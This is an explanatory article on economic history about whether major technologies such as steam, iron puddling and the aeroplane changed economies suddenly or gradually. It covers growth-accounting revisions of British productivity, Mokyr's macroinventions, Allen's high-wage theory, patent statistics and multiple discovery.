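# Macroinventions, general purpose technologies and gradualism in economic history

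## What is the dispute over sudden and gradual technological change?

Economic historians disagree about whether major technologies such as steam power, railways, electricity and printing changed economies suddenly or gradually. Some argue that an inventor finds a radically new technique, which the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls a macroinvention, and an economy that had hardly grown for centuries starts to grow. Gradualists answer that each of these technologies came out of a long series of small improvements, that users adopted it over decades, and that its effect on national output came late and was small in any single year. There is the same dispute about general purpose technologies. Many sectors use these technologies, which have long scope for improvement and make further innovation by their users worthwhile.

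Much of the evidence concerns the British industrial revolution, from about the 1760s to the 1830s. Its famous inventions include James Watt's steam engine, the spinning machines of Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton, and Henry Cort's process for refining iron. Writers of the 1960s, following the American economist W. W. Rostow, described the period as a "take-off". Most specialists now doubt, for reasons of measurement, that national output took off at all.

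### Three senses of "sudden"

Invention is the first time somebody makes a technique work. Innovation, as economists use the word, is its first commercial use. Diffusion is its later spread among possible users, which can last for generations. People who argue over whether a technology was sudden often have different dates in mind, so their claims need separating. A technology is sudden in technical capability if, within a few years, it lets people do something that was previously impossible or far more expensive. It is sudden in use if most potential users adopt it within a few years. It is sudden in output growth if it sharply changes the growth rate of the whole economy.

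Watt's steam engine was a sudden technical improvement, but its adoption and economic effects were slow. Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian whose estimates are used throughout the debate, gives the dates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). Watt patented the engine in 1769, and it needed less than half as much coal as the older Newcomen engine for the same power. But steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower, and its main effect on productivity growth came some 80 years after Watt's patent. Railways spread much faster, though they relied on the steam engine, which was already old. Britain opened its first major line in 1830 and had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s.

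The three senses are partly connected. A technology cannot change national output much until many people use it, so a sudden change in growth requires fairly quick adoption. But quick adoption does not guarantee a change in growth, because the users may be a small part of the economy or may gain little over what they had before.

### Growth accounting

Patents and engine counts can date an invention and its spread. Dating a change in growth, and deciding how much of it to credit to technology, takes a calculation that economists call growth accounting. It starts from a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

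$$Y = A K^{a} L^{1-a}$$

Here Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, ships) and L is labour. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when capital grows by 1% and labour stays the same. Because the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined inputs.

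Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns this into a statement about growth rates, with g for the growth rate of each item:

$$g_Y = a\,g_K + (1-a)\,g_L + g_A$$

Historians can estimate the growth of output, capital and labour from records. They set a equal to the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, because in a competitive economy a unit of capital earns what it adds to output. In this equation that amount is aY/K, so K units together earn aY. The only remaining unknown is the growth of A, which is also called the residual because they find it by subtraction.

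Crafts applied this procedure to Britain in 1831–73, setting a, the weight on capital, at 0.4. Capital grew at about 2.25% a year, so it contributed 0.4 × 2.25, or 0.90 percentage points. Labour grew at about 1.25% a year and contributed 0.6 × 1.25, or 0.75 points. Output grew at 2.4%, so TFP growth was the remaining 0.75 points.

On this reckoning, TFP accounts for a little under a third of the growth of output, but roughly two thirds of the growth of output per worker. Output per worker grew at about 1.15% a year (2.4 less 1.25), of which capital deepening, the growth of capital per worker, supplied 0.40 points and TFP the other 0.75. A claim that technology explained "most" or "little" of growth in this period is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to total output or output per worker.

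The residual, or TFP growth, is also only an indirect measure of technology. Better organisation of work raises it, and so do errors in the data. It leaves out some technology, because a new kind of machine counts as capital. Since the residual is what remains after subtracting the contributions of inputs from output growth, any overstatement of output growth raises it by the same amount.

### How the estimates fell

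That last property explains most of the change in how the industrial revolution is understood. In 1981 Charles Feinstein calculated that British TFP grew at 0.2% a year in 1760–1800, 1.3% in 1801–30 and 0.8% in 1831–60. The surge came when readers of the inventors' biographies would expect it. Over the next decade, Crafts and the economic historian Knick Harley revised the estimates and eliminated most of the surge. In Crafts's later accounts for 1780–1831, output grows at 1.7% a year, with capital contributing 0.60 percentage points, labour 0.80 and TFP only 0.30.

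In *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (2003), Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth explained the change. Feinstein had relied on the national output figures of Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who calculated real output by dividing money incomes by a price index. Crafts found that the index was unsuitable. An index that understates a rise in prices, or overstates a fall, makes real output appear to grow faster than it did.

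Harley corrected the weights given to different industries. An index of industrial production averages the growth rates of many industries, and each industry's weight should reflect its size. Harley argued that the existing index, which Walther Hoffmann published in 1955, gave far too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing large industry of the age. Suppose that one industry grows at 6% a year and all the others at 1%. Total industrial output grows at 2.5% if the fast industry has a weight of 30%, but at 1.5% if its weight is 10%, even though each industry's growth rate is the same in both cases.

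Crafts returned to the accounts in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), with newer output data and with hours worked in place of a count of workers. The successive estimates for the early nineteenth century compare as follows, in per cent a year:

| Estimate | Output growth | Capital growth | Labour growth | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein 1981 (1801–30) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
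| Crafts 1985 (1801–31) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Crafts and Harley 1992 (1801–31) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Crafts 2019 (1800–30) | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.19 |

The inputs differ little from row to row. Crafts and Harley's estimate of TFP growth is 0.95 points lower than Feinstein's, and 0.8 of those points come from their lower figure for output. The revision concerns how much Britain produced and is not evidence against the inventions themselves.

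Antràs and Voth checked the estimates of TFP growth by using prices instead of the shaky output data on which so much depends. National output equals what labour, capital and land earn, so if an economy gets more out of the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra as wages, profits or rents. TFP growth therefore equals the growth of real wages, of the return on capital and of land rents, each weighted by its share of income. Antràs and Voth again found slow growth; Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, gives an early version of their figure for 1801–31 as 0.5% a year. Their method uses different data but shares assumptions with the output method. If the economy was far from competitive, or if returns to scale were increasing, both methods are wrong by the same amount.

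### What the totals can hide

The best-known objection came from the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990; final version 1992). They distrusted national aggregates in general and argued that these missed the real break, which was in population, regional specialisation, the organisation of work and the employment of women and children. Averaging a transformed cotton district with a dozen farming counties gives a modest growth rate that nobody in the cotton district experienced. They also questioned the assumption of constant returns to scale.

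Crafts and Harley restated their view in the same year in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). Their view already included a revolution of another kind. As Antràs and Voth summarise it, large numbers of workers moved from agriculture into industry, and productivity rose very fast in cotton and iron, but those industries were too small to change the national total much before the mid-nineteenth century. Crafts's later figures support the point about size. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only 13.4% of the workforce in 1851. In his 2002 paper, he attributes 0.34 of the 0.56 percentage points of annual TFP growth in 1780–1860 to a few modernised sectors (cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways).

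The two sides were partly talking about different things. Berg and Hudson had a strong case that a national average is a poor guide to what happened in a trade or a district, and a sudden change in either is compatible with everything Crafts and Harley calculated. But regional upheaval alone cannot establish that Britain's output growth changed suddenly, because that claim is about the national total. Berg and Hudson continued the debate in *Growth and change* (1994) but did not settle it.

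Other critics challenged the total directly, and Antràs and Voth review several of them. Julian Hoppit pointed out that the weights rest on thin evidence about how much value each industry added. R. V. Jackson gave fast-growing industries more weight and found a break in the trend of industrial output as early as the 1780s. Crafts and Harley accepted his series as a possible reading of the same data, and overall it is fairly close to theirs. Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records to argue that Crafts and Harley had understated the growth of cotton output. His correction would raise national growth markedly, but other historians have not generally accepted that his price series is better.

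Peter Temin's argument is harder to dismiss because he did not use the output figures. He reasoned that if productivity had risen only in cotton, iron and a few other trades, Britain should have begun to import most other manufactures. It continued to export them, which suggests that improvement was widespread. Crafts and Harley replied with a simulated model of the economy in which narrow productivity growth could coexist with the observed trade. Antràs and Voth remark that the model has some puzzling implications, so the reply shows little more than that the two can be reconciled.

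In *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution*, Greasley and Oxley (1997) made a statistical case for a break. They identified 1780–1851 as a period when shocks to industrial output had long-term effects, which would make the industrial revolution a distinct period in the record. But this claim is about how long the effects of shocks lasted, and that can change even if the average growth rate rises only gradually.

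Population growth gives another reason to think that slow growth in output per worker conceals a break. Crafts reports in his 2020 paper that output per worker rose by only about 16% in the fifty years after 1770, while population growth rose from about 0.36% to 1.13% a year. Models of the earlier economy suggest that it could have supported population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. In that economy, the extra people would have pushed real wages down by about a quarter, but real wages instead rose by about 12%. Crafts had already allowed in 2002 that technical innovation could account for the whole acceleration in output per worker after 1780, which was a little under half a percentage point a year, and that one could still call the period a "historical discontinuity".

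### Where later national accounts leave the matter

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and their co-authors published new estimates of British output from 1270 to 1870. They built the estimates for the years before 1855 from production data. The new estimates supersede Deane and Cole's figures and broadly confirm those of Crafts and Harley, but put output growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century slightly lower still.

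Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011) cast doubt on the idea that the true revolution was a shift of labour from farms to workshops. They found that a substantial part of that shift had taken place before 1700. If Britain already had many industrial workers by the middle of the eighteenth century, then fewer people moved into industry afterwards, and each worker's output must have risen faster to yield the same growth in industrial production. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts therefore raised his estimate of industrial labour productivity growth above those of the 1980s, though not as high as those of earlier writers.

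The size of the residual remains uncertain, and the treatment of land can double it. In 2019 Crafts estimated that TFP grew by 0.19% a year in 1800–30. In 2020 he estimated 0.38%, with almost the same growth of output, capital and labour. For the later estimate, he counted land as a separate input with a weight of 0.15 and lowered the weight on capital from 0.4 to 0.25. Because land hardly grew, this reduced the growth of combined inputs and raised the residual. Even the higher figure is less than a third of Feinstein's.

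Crafts himself produced many of these numbers, which is a reason to rely more on Antràs and Voth's work with prices and Broadberry and his co-authors' work with output. Both support the same conclusion. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) concluded from the newer research that productivity growth accelerated gradually, but that the cause of the faster technical progress remained in dispute. In the 2019 accounts, TFP growth did not reach the pace that Feinstein had found for 1801–30 until half a century later, when it was 1.34% a year in 1856–73.

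## What is a macroinvention, and does the distinction hold up?

Joel Mokyr introduced the term "macroinvention" in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), a history of technology from antiquity to the First World War. He defined it as an invention in which "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent ..." (out of nothing). Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". Both definitions concern ideas and how they arise, not their use or effect on output, so an invention can be a macroinvention however fast it spread and whether or not it changed growth.

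Mokyr also argued that the two kinds of invention have different causes, as Nuvolari (2026) explains in *Innovation as economic history*. In his account, macroinventions typically come from lucky discoveries and respond only weakly to prices and rewards, while microinventions come from deliberate search, build on one another and follow market incentives. If Mokyr is right, knowing a country's wages and fuel prices helps us predict a good deal about how its techniques will improve, but very little about when the next breakthrough will come.

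He held that each kind needs the other. A radical idea is usually crude at first, and few people can use it at a profit. Edmund Cartwright's power loom of the 1780s worked, but its defects kept most weavers on the handloom until Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts improved it. Small improvements to any one technique become harder to find and eventually run out, unless a new idea opens another line of work.

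### Species and paradigms

Mokyr took a model for this pattern from biology. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972 that species change little for long periods and that new species appear in geologically short bursts. They called this punctuated equilibrium, and Mokyr applied the term to techniques in *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990). A macroinvention corresponds to the appearance of a new species, and microinventions to its later adaptation. The analogy is loose because people improve machines deliberately, whereas mutations are undirected.

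Clark (1993), in *Economic growth in history and in theory*, found the distinction reasonable but thought the evolutionary theory around it too general to be proved wrong. Mokyr attributed macroinventions to luck, but he explained the clusters he observed in the late Middle Ages and the industrial revolution by saying that some societies were more receptive to them. Clark objected that Mokyr had no measure of receptiveness, without which the theory is compatible with almost any set of dates.

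Others had already made a similar distinction using the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists mostly solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, until a revolution replaces it. Edward Constant, who studied the turbojet, extended this to engineering in 1973, and Giovanni Dosi developed the idea in 1982. A technological paradigm is the shared understanding, among people who work on a technique, of which problems are worth solving, which methods are acceptable and what counts as an improvement. In these terms, microinventions are the work done within a paradigm, and a macroinvention is roughly the start of a new one.

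The idea of a paradigm better fits breakthroughs that have no single date. Mokyr treated Philippe Lebon's "thermolamp", patented in France, as the macroinvention behind gas lighting, and the later British equipment of William Murdock and Samuel Clegg as microinventions. But gas lighting needed a system for making, storing and distributing gas, so it is hard to pick out one founding invention. Mokyr accepted in 1999 that a new paradigm sometimes takes several steps. If a macroinvention can consist of several steps, then whether it was sudden depends partly on how finely the historian divides it.

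### Novelty and economic importance

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 fits the definition fairly well. It let steam into a cylinder under a piston and condensed it with cold water, so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down and worked a pump. Nobody had built a practical engine like it before, but its main ideas had precedents. Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698, and Denis Papin had demonstrated a piston driven by condensing steam in the 1690s.

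James Watt's separate condenser is harder to classify. Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder at every stroke and then reheated it. Watt condensed the steam in a second vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. He called his patent a "method of lessening the consumption of steam and fuel in fire engines". The condenser improved an existing technique, so by the wording of Mokyr's definitions it is a microinvention. Yet it usually ranks near the top of lists of great inventions.

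The mismatch is larger still for Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784. A puddler stirred molten pig iron in a furnace where the coal heated the metal without touching it, until the carbon burned off and left wrought iron. The Cranage brothers had patented the refining of iron in a furnace of this type in 1766, and Peter Onions patented a process close to Cort's in 1783. Puddling therefore had clear precedents, yet it ended British ironmasters' dependence on charcoal and became their main way of making wrought iron.

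Mokyr counts the hot-air balloon as a macroinvention, although it had almost no effect on output. The Montgolfier brothers' balloon carried people into the air in 1783, which no earlier device had done. John Barber's gas turbine of 1791 and Robert Stirling's hot-air engine of 1816 were also radical ideas that had no large economic effect at the time, partly because engineers could not yet build them well enough. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2005) makes the same point about medieval Europe. Europeans invented the mechanical clock and spectacles in those centuries, but it is hard to argue that such inventions did much for total output while most people worked on farms and farming changed very slowly.

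An invention can therefore be very novel but economically unimportant, or the reverse. The importance of steam or iron in the nineteenth century does not show that the inventions behind them had no clear precedent. The distinction between macroinventions and microinventions works well for separating the origin of an idea from its later development. It works less well for classifying inventions, because Watt's condenser and Cort's furnace fall into one category by novelty and the other by economic effect.

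### Allen's high-wage account

The economic historian Robert Allen gave Mokyr's term a different meaning. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he described macroinventions as inventions that sharply change the proportions of labour, capital and energy used in production. The famous British ones replaced workers with machines and coal. Allen attributed this to Britain's high wages compared with the price of coal and the cost of capital.

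Suppose a machine does the work of two people and costs £30 a year in capital and fuel. If a worker costs £20 a year, the machine saves its owner £10 a year, but if a worker costs £10, it loses him £10, and he would be foolish to buy it however well he understood it. The same reasoning applies to the inventor, who has to spend years turning an idea into a working machine. He and his backers will pay for that only if they expect enough buyers, so inventors develop labour-saving machines in the country where labour is expensive.

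On this account, luck matters much less. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, points out that the theory appeals partly because many early machines were simple, which raises the question of why nobody had built them earlier or elsewhere. Allen attributed their later spread to microinventions, which he thought saved capital and fuel as well as labour. If improvements cut the yearly cost of the imaginary machine from £30 to £15, it becomes profitable in the low-wage country too.

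Some of the disagreement comes from Mokyr and Allen using "macroinvention" differently. Crafts noted in 2011 that an innovation goes through three stages: the idea, the investment that produces a working version, and gradual improvement. Mokyr's macroinvention is mainly the first stage, while Allen's includes the second, where money matters. Watt thought of the condenser on a Sunday walk in May 1765, then experimented for more than ten years before he had a satisfactory engine. Those experiments are part of the macroinvention under Allen's definition, but mostly not under Mokyr's.

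They also disagree about facts. Mokyr replied that many inventions of the period did not save labour. Some were new products, and Cort promised better iron and a higher yield in his patent. In Mokyr's view, prices might influence the direction in which inventors searched but could not explain why the search had become so productive. He argued that Britain's advantage lay in its engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights, who he thought were better than any elsewhere, and he credited the British system of apprenticeship for their skill.

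There is also a problem with the wages themselves. Employers care about the cost of getting a job done, and a worker who is paid twice as much but does twice as much work is no more expensive. Mokyr and his co-authors argue that English labourers' higher productivity meant that unskilled labour was no cheaper in France. Other historians, including Jane Humphries, Benjamin Schneider and Judy Stephenson, have questioned whether eighteenth-century Britain had a high-wage economy at all, and Allen has defended his view against such criticism.

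### Evidence from the English counties

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, found that industry grew between the 1760s and the 1830s in English counties that began with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill. The old textile districts of the south, where wages were higher, declined. This is the opposite of what we might expect if high wages encouraged mechanisation.

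In the working paper of the same title, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) compared the share of men employed in textiles in 1831 across 41 counties. No census recorded skills in the 1790s, so they used the 1851 census to count the mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over born in each county. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. Skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the variation between counties. A county with 1% more skilled men had about 2% more of its men in textiles, and a county with 1% higher wages had about 6% fewer. Literacy, local banks and distance from coal explained little more.

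Cotton mills may already have created demand for mechanics by the 1790s, which would make the skill a result of industry and not a cause. To address this, Kelly and colleagues predicted each county's later skills from the price of becoming an apprentice watchmaker in the mid-eighteenth century, before the mills. They reasoned that an apprenticeship was cheaper where metalworkers were common. Their estimates hardly changed. They also looked at trades in which techniques were not changing, such as shoemaking and woodworking, and found that skill and low wages did little to explain where those trades grew.

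This is good evidence that skilled workers mattered, but weaker evidence against Allen's theory, because his main comparison is between countries. High wages in Britain as a whole could have made it worthwhile to develop a spinning machine, and manufacturers could then have put the machines wherever British labour was cheapest. The county figures show where people used the new techniques, but not why inventors looked for them.

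### Ranking the patents

For a long time, all sides argued from the histories of particular inventors and machines. Mokyr wrote in 1990 that patent statistics could not separate radical inventions from minor ones. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, tried to separate them using all 13,070 English patents granted from 1700 to 1850.

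They scored each patent in three ways. The first score counts the references to the patent that Bennet Woodcroft, a Patent Office official, collected from the technical and legal literature in the nineteenth century. The second counts how many of ten modern reference books on science and technology mention the invention. The third counts how many of nine biographical dictionaries and similar lists mention the inventor. They adjusted each score for the decade and the industry, then used a statistical model to extract the factor common to all three.

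Combining the scores corrects some odd results. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which sped up weaving, has only one reference in Woodcroft's index. Jonathan Hulls's steamboat of 1736 has nine, though there is no record that anyone tried it. All ten modern reference books include the shuttle, and none includes the steamboat.

Nuvolari and colleagues counted the top 0.5% of patents, about 65 in all, as macroinventions. Watt's condenser ranks first. The list also includes James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame, Charles Wheatstone's telegraph, Andrew Meikle's threshing machine, Joseph Aspdin's Portland cement, Barber's turbine and Stirling's engine. Clegg's gasometer ranks 69th, just outside the group. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule and the balloon are missing because nobody patented them in Britain, and Newcomen's engine is missing because Savery's patent covered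 it.

Such gaps may be common. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found that over 40% of the notable British inventors in their sample never took out a patent. The index also measures how much notice an invention has attracted, not its novelty. Watt's first place shows that historians think the condenser was important, but it doesn't show whether the idea had a precedent.

Nuvolari and colleagues studied the role of chance by looking at the dates of inventions. If inventions arrive independently, the number per year should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If one invention makes others more likely soon afterwards, inventions bunch together and the variance exceeds the mean. They found bunching among microinventions but not among macroinventions. Only the number of microinventions moved with national output. By 1800 over half of the period's macroinventions had appeared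 but only 16% of its microinventions, which fits Mokyr's view that breakthroughs open the way for improvements.

They read the dates as a sign that chance played a large part, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Their own estimates imply that the average rate rose from about one macroinvention every forty years in 1700 to roughly three every four years soon after 1800, and later fell. The breakthroughs were scattered irregularly around this average, but something must have caused the average itself to change. With only 65 events in 151 years, moderate bunching would also be easy to miss. And a random pattern of dates need not mean lucky discoveries, since many separate, well-planned projects finishing at different times would produce one too.

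Zorina Khan and Kenneth Sokoloff, however, found in 1993 that 160 "great inventors" in the United States were more active when business was good and clustered where transport was cheap. Both findings suggest that the prospect of profit affected major inventions as well as minor ones.

On factor prices, the British patents give Allen some support. For the eighteenth century, Nuvolari and colleagues compared the aims and effects of 34 macroinventions with the historian Christine MacLeod's earlier figures for all patents from 1660 to 1799:

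| Per cent of patents | Macroinventions | All patents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor claimed to save labour | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Inventor claimed to save capital or raw materials | 8.8 | 30.8 |
| Inventor claimed to improve quality | 32.4 | 29.3 |
| Invention actually saved labour | 38.2 | 15.3 |

Inventors were reluctant to advertise that they were putting people out of work, so the last row is the best guide. Thirteen of the 34 macroinventions saved labour, a much higher share than among patents in general. This is because about half of the macroinventions were machines, compared with little more than a fifth of the microinventions. Nuvolari and colleagues caution that this does not show that high wages prompted anyone to invent the machines.

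The evidence supports Allen less well on who the inventors were. He expected macroinventions to come mostly from outsiders, who would be less attached to a trade's existing methods, but outsiders were no more likely than others to produce one. Engineers had about three times the odds of other patentees, after allowing for the decade and the industry. This also counts against a theory of pure luck, because luck alone would not favour engineers.

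Nuvolari and colleagues conclude that Allen and Mokyr are both partly right. In their view, prices influenced where inventors searched, skill made the search more effective, and chance helped decide who succeeded. In 2026 Nuvolari still thought the two accounts would probably come to be seen as complementary, though he described the debate as ongoing. This position is sensible, but it doesn't settle Allen and Mokyr's main disagreement, which is whether the breakthroughs would have happened in Britain without high wages.

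Mokyr's explanation of Britain's lead relies less on macroinventions than his reputation might suggest. By 2009 he was arguing that Britain's advantage lay in improving and adapting new ideas, wherever they came from. For example, the French chemist Claude Berthollet came up with chlorine bleaching in the 1780s, but Charles Tennant of Glasgow patented the bleaching powder that made it convenient to use.

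## Would the great inventions have come soon anyway?

Allen and Mokyr disagree about what a country needs to produce breakthroughs. A similar dispute concerns how much breakthroughs depend on particular individuals. On the heroic account of invention, a new technique exists because one exceptional person thought of it, and without James Watt or the Wright brothers the world would have waited a long time for an efficient steam engine or an aeroplane. The opposing view is that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge, materials and demand exist, so somebody else would soon have made it. The main evidence for this view is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery.

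### Heroes and cumulative synthesis

In *Heroes of Invention* (2007), the historian Christine MacLeod traced how inventors came to be seen as heroes. In eighteenth-century Britain, they had a poor reputation as "projectors", people who sought money for doubtful schemes. In the nineteenth century they got statues, biographies and public honours. The Prime Minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a meeting in 1824 to raise money for a monument to Watt, and a huge statue of him went up in Westminster Abbey. MacLeod argues that several groups found such heroes useful. Liberals could credit Britain's power to peaceful industry rather than to aristocrats and generals, and radical artisans could claim the inventors as their own. These political motives help explain why the public remembers individual inventors, but they don't show that the inventors' achievements were exaggerated.

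In *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929, revised 1954), the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher described invention as a four-step process that leaves room for individual talent. He called it cumulative synthesis. First, somebody perceives a problem, usually that an existing way of meeting a need is incomplete. Earlier work or chance then sets the stage by bringing together the elements of a solution. In the third step, the act of insight, somebody sees how the elements fit together. The writer William Rosen, quoted in Linda Hall Library's *Inventions*, describes this as happening "all-at-once". Finally, in critical revision, people test and refine the idea until it works well.

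The law professor Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, gives a history of the aeroplane that fits these steps. By the 1890s Otto Lilienthal had made many glider flights, but nobody could control a glider reliably, and he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights saw control as the unsolved problem. Others had already worked out much of the design. George Cayley had described the basic layout of fixed wings, fuselage and tail, Alphonse Pénaud had designed a tail that made the craft more stable, and Horatio Phillips had developed curved wing sections. In 1899 the brothers wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for all the information it had on flight, and they consulted the engineer Octave Chanute.

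The Wright brothers' insight was that a pilot could balance and turn the craft by twisting its wings, so that one side lifted more than the other. Revising the design took years. Twisting the wings also increased the drag on one side, which could swing the glider the wrong way, so in 1902 they added a movable rudder and linked it to the cables that twisted the wings. Their powered flights of December 1903 each lasted less than a minute, but by late 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour.

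The linked rudder was itself a small invention, with its own problem and insight. Usher thought that a large invention combines many smaller ones like this, each of which goes through the four steps. The aeroplane can therefore result from a century of accumulation and still depend on several sudden ideas. Usher rejected both the heroic account and the belief that social need produces inventions automatically. But we can't tell from his four steps whether somebody else would soon have had the same insight if the Wrights had stayed with bicycles.

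### Lists of multiple discoveries

In their 1922 article *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiple discoveries. Well-known multiple discoveries include calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases in 1961. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, engineers and lawyers had been pointing out such cases for a century and a half.

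Merton argued that a discovery made only once is the unusual case, and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Other people made them again without knowing about his work, so the discoveries can't have depended on his particular mind.

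Merton also thought that many discoveries have only one discoverer because rivals abandon their work when they learn that somebody has beaten them. This surely happens, but it makes his claim hard to test, because two discoverers count as evidence for it and a single discoverer is also compatible with it. Merton himself called the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes this phrase, then suggests that historians look instead at individual theorems and the clever people who found them.

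Lemley applied the argument to famous patents. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone papers at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, though Gray's was a "caveat", a notice that he was working on the invention. The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented telegraphs so close together in time that none could have learned from the others. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines at about the same time. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other, and Noyce had no doubt that somebody else would have done it very soon if his company hadn't.

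Lemley gives several reasons why different people should often make the same invention at about the same time. A new demand reaches many inventors at once, and so does a cheaper or better component. Inventors also draw on much of the same knowledge, and physics limits the number of designs that work. He found few exceptions, and most of those, such as penicillin, began with an accident. The one clear case of a deliberate invention with no close rival was Chester Carlson's photocopier.

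### When are two inventions the same?

In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), written for the patent-law site IPWatchdog, John Howells and Ron Katznelson argued that none of the examples they examined from Lemley's paper was a near-simultaneous invention. Lemley had described the Wrights and Glenn Curtiss as rivals in a race to fly. The Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903. According to Howells and Katznelson, Curtiss first approached the field in May 1906, when he tried to sell the Wrights engines. If those dates are right, Curtiss can't count as an independent inventor of the aeroplane.

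The light bulb is a harder case. Lemley credited William Sawyer and Albon Man with the incandescent lamp and Thomas Edison with a better filament. Howells and Katznelson answered that Sawyer and Man's lamps burned for only a few hours, while Edison's lasted about a hundred times as long, and that this longer life made electric lighting a practical business. The number of possible inventors depends on how the invention is defined. Several people made a conductor glow inside a glass bulb before Edison, but there are far fewer candidates for a lamp that lasted long enough to sell. Howells and Katznelson still go too far in saying that Edison had no rival. Joseph Swan was demonstrating carbon lamps in England in 1879, and Edison later merged his British business with Swan's.

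In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) complained of personal attacks and asked readers to look closely at what his critics had written. Howells and Katznelson then observed in *Rebuttal Finale* that he had begun to write about "sequential improvement", a term not used in his article. The objection has some force, because a chain of people who each improve a device is different from several people inventing the same device. Lemley's article had already combined the two by concluding that major inventions came from simultaneous invention, incremental development or both. Edison's reliance on earlier work doesn't show that anybody else was about to make a durable lamp.

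Another problem is that the lists include only cases that somebody noticed. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show only that multiple discovery is possible. To know how common it is, we would also need to count the discoveries that only one person made, which people compiling lists of multiples have no reason to do. Famous inventions are also likely to be ones that many people were trying to make.

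### Multiples that arise from many attempts

Even a complete and accurate list would not prove that inventions are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a tree with a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples will have two or three hands on them, and others will have none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea in the late 1970s and collected 1,434 multiples to test it.

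If the attempts are independent and each has a small chance of success, the number of times that people make a given invention follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}\,m^{k}}{k!}$$

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k people succeed, and m is the mean number of successes per possible invention. Nuvolari and his co-authors used the same distribution to study how many inventions appeared in each year, whereas here it gives the number of inventors for each invention. The probability that nobody succeeds is e to the power −m, and the probability of exactly one success is m times that. The other columns in this table follow from those two:

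| Mean successes (m) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

With a mean of one, about 42% of the inventions that people make are multiples, so a historian would find many striking coincidences. But nobody makes 37% of the possible inventions, and these leave no record for the historian to find.

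The mean is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If three thousand people reach into Price's tree instead of one thousand, the mean rises from one to three and the share of multiples from 42% to 84%, although the apples are no easier to find. Multiples are frequent when somebody is likely to succeed, but that likelihood depends on how many people are trying. If most of them stopped, many of the supposedly inevitable inventions would not appear.

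The simple model fits discoveries with two or three claimants fairly well, but it fits those with the most claimants badly. Merton's 264 cases included 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three, 17 with four, 6 with five and 11 with six or more. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.85 would give about 195, 55, 12 and 2 in the first four groups, and fewer than one in the last. The obvious explanation is that the mean differs from one invention to another, because many people work on some problems and almost nobody works on others. In that case, the share of multiples among known inventions is a poor guide to how many possible inventions people have missed.

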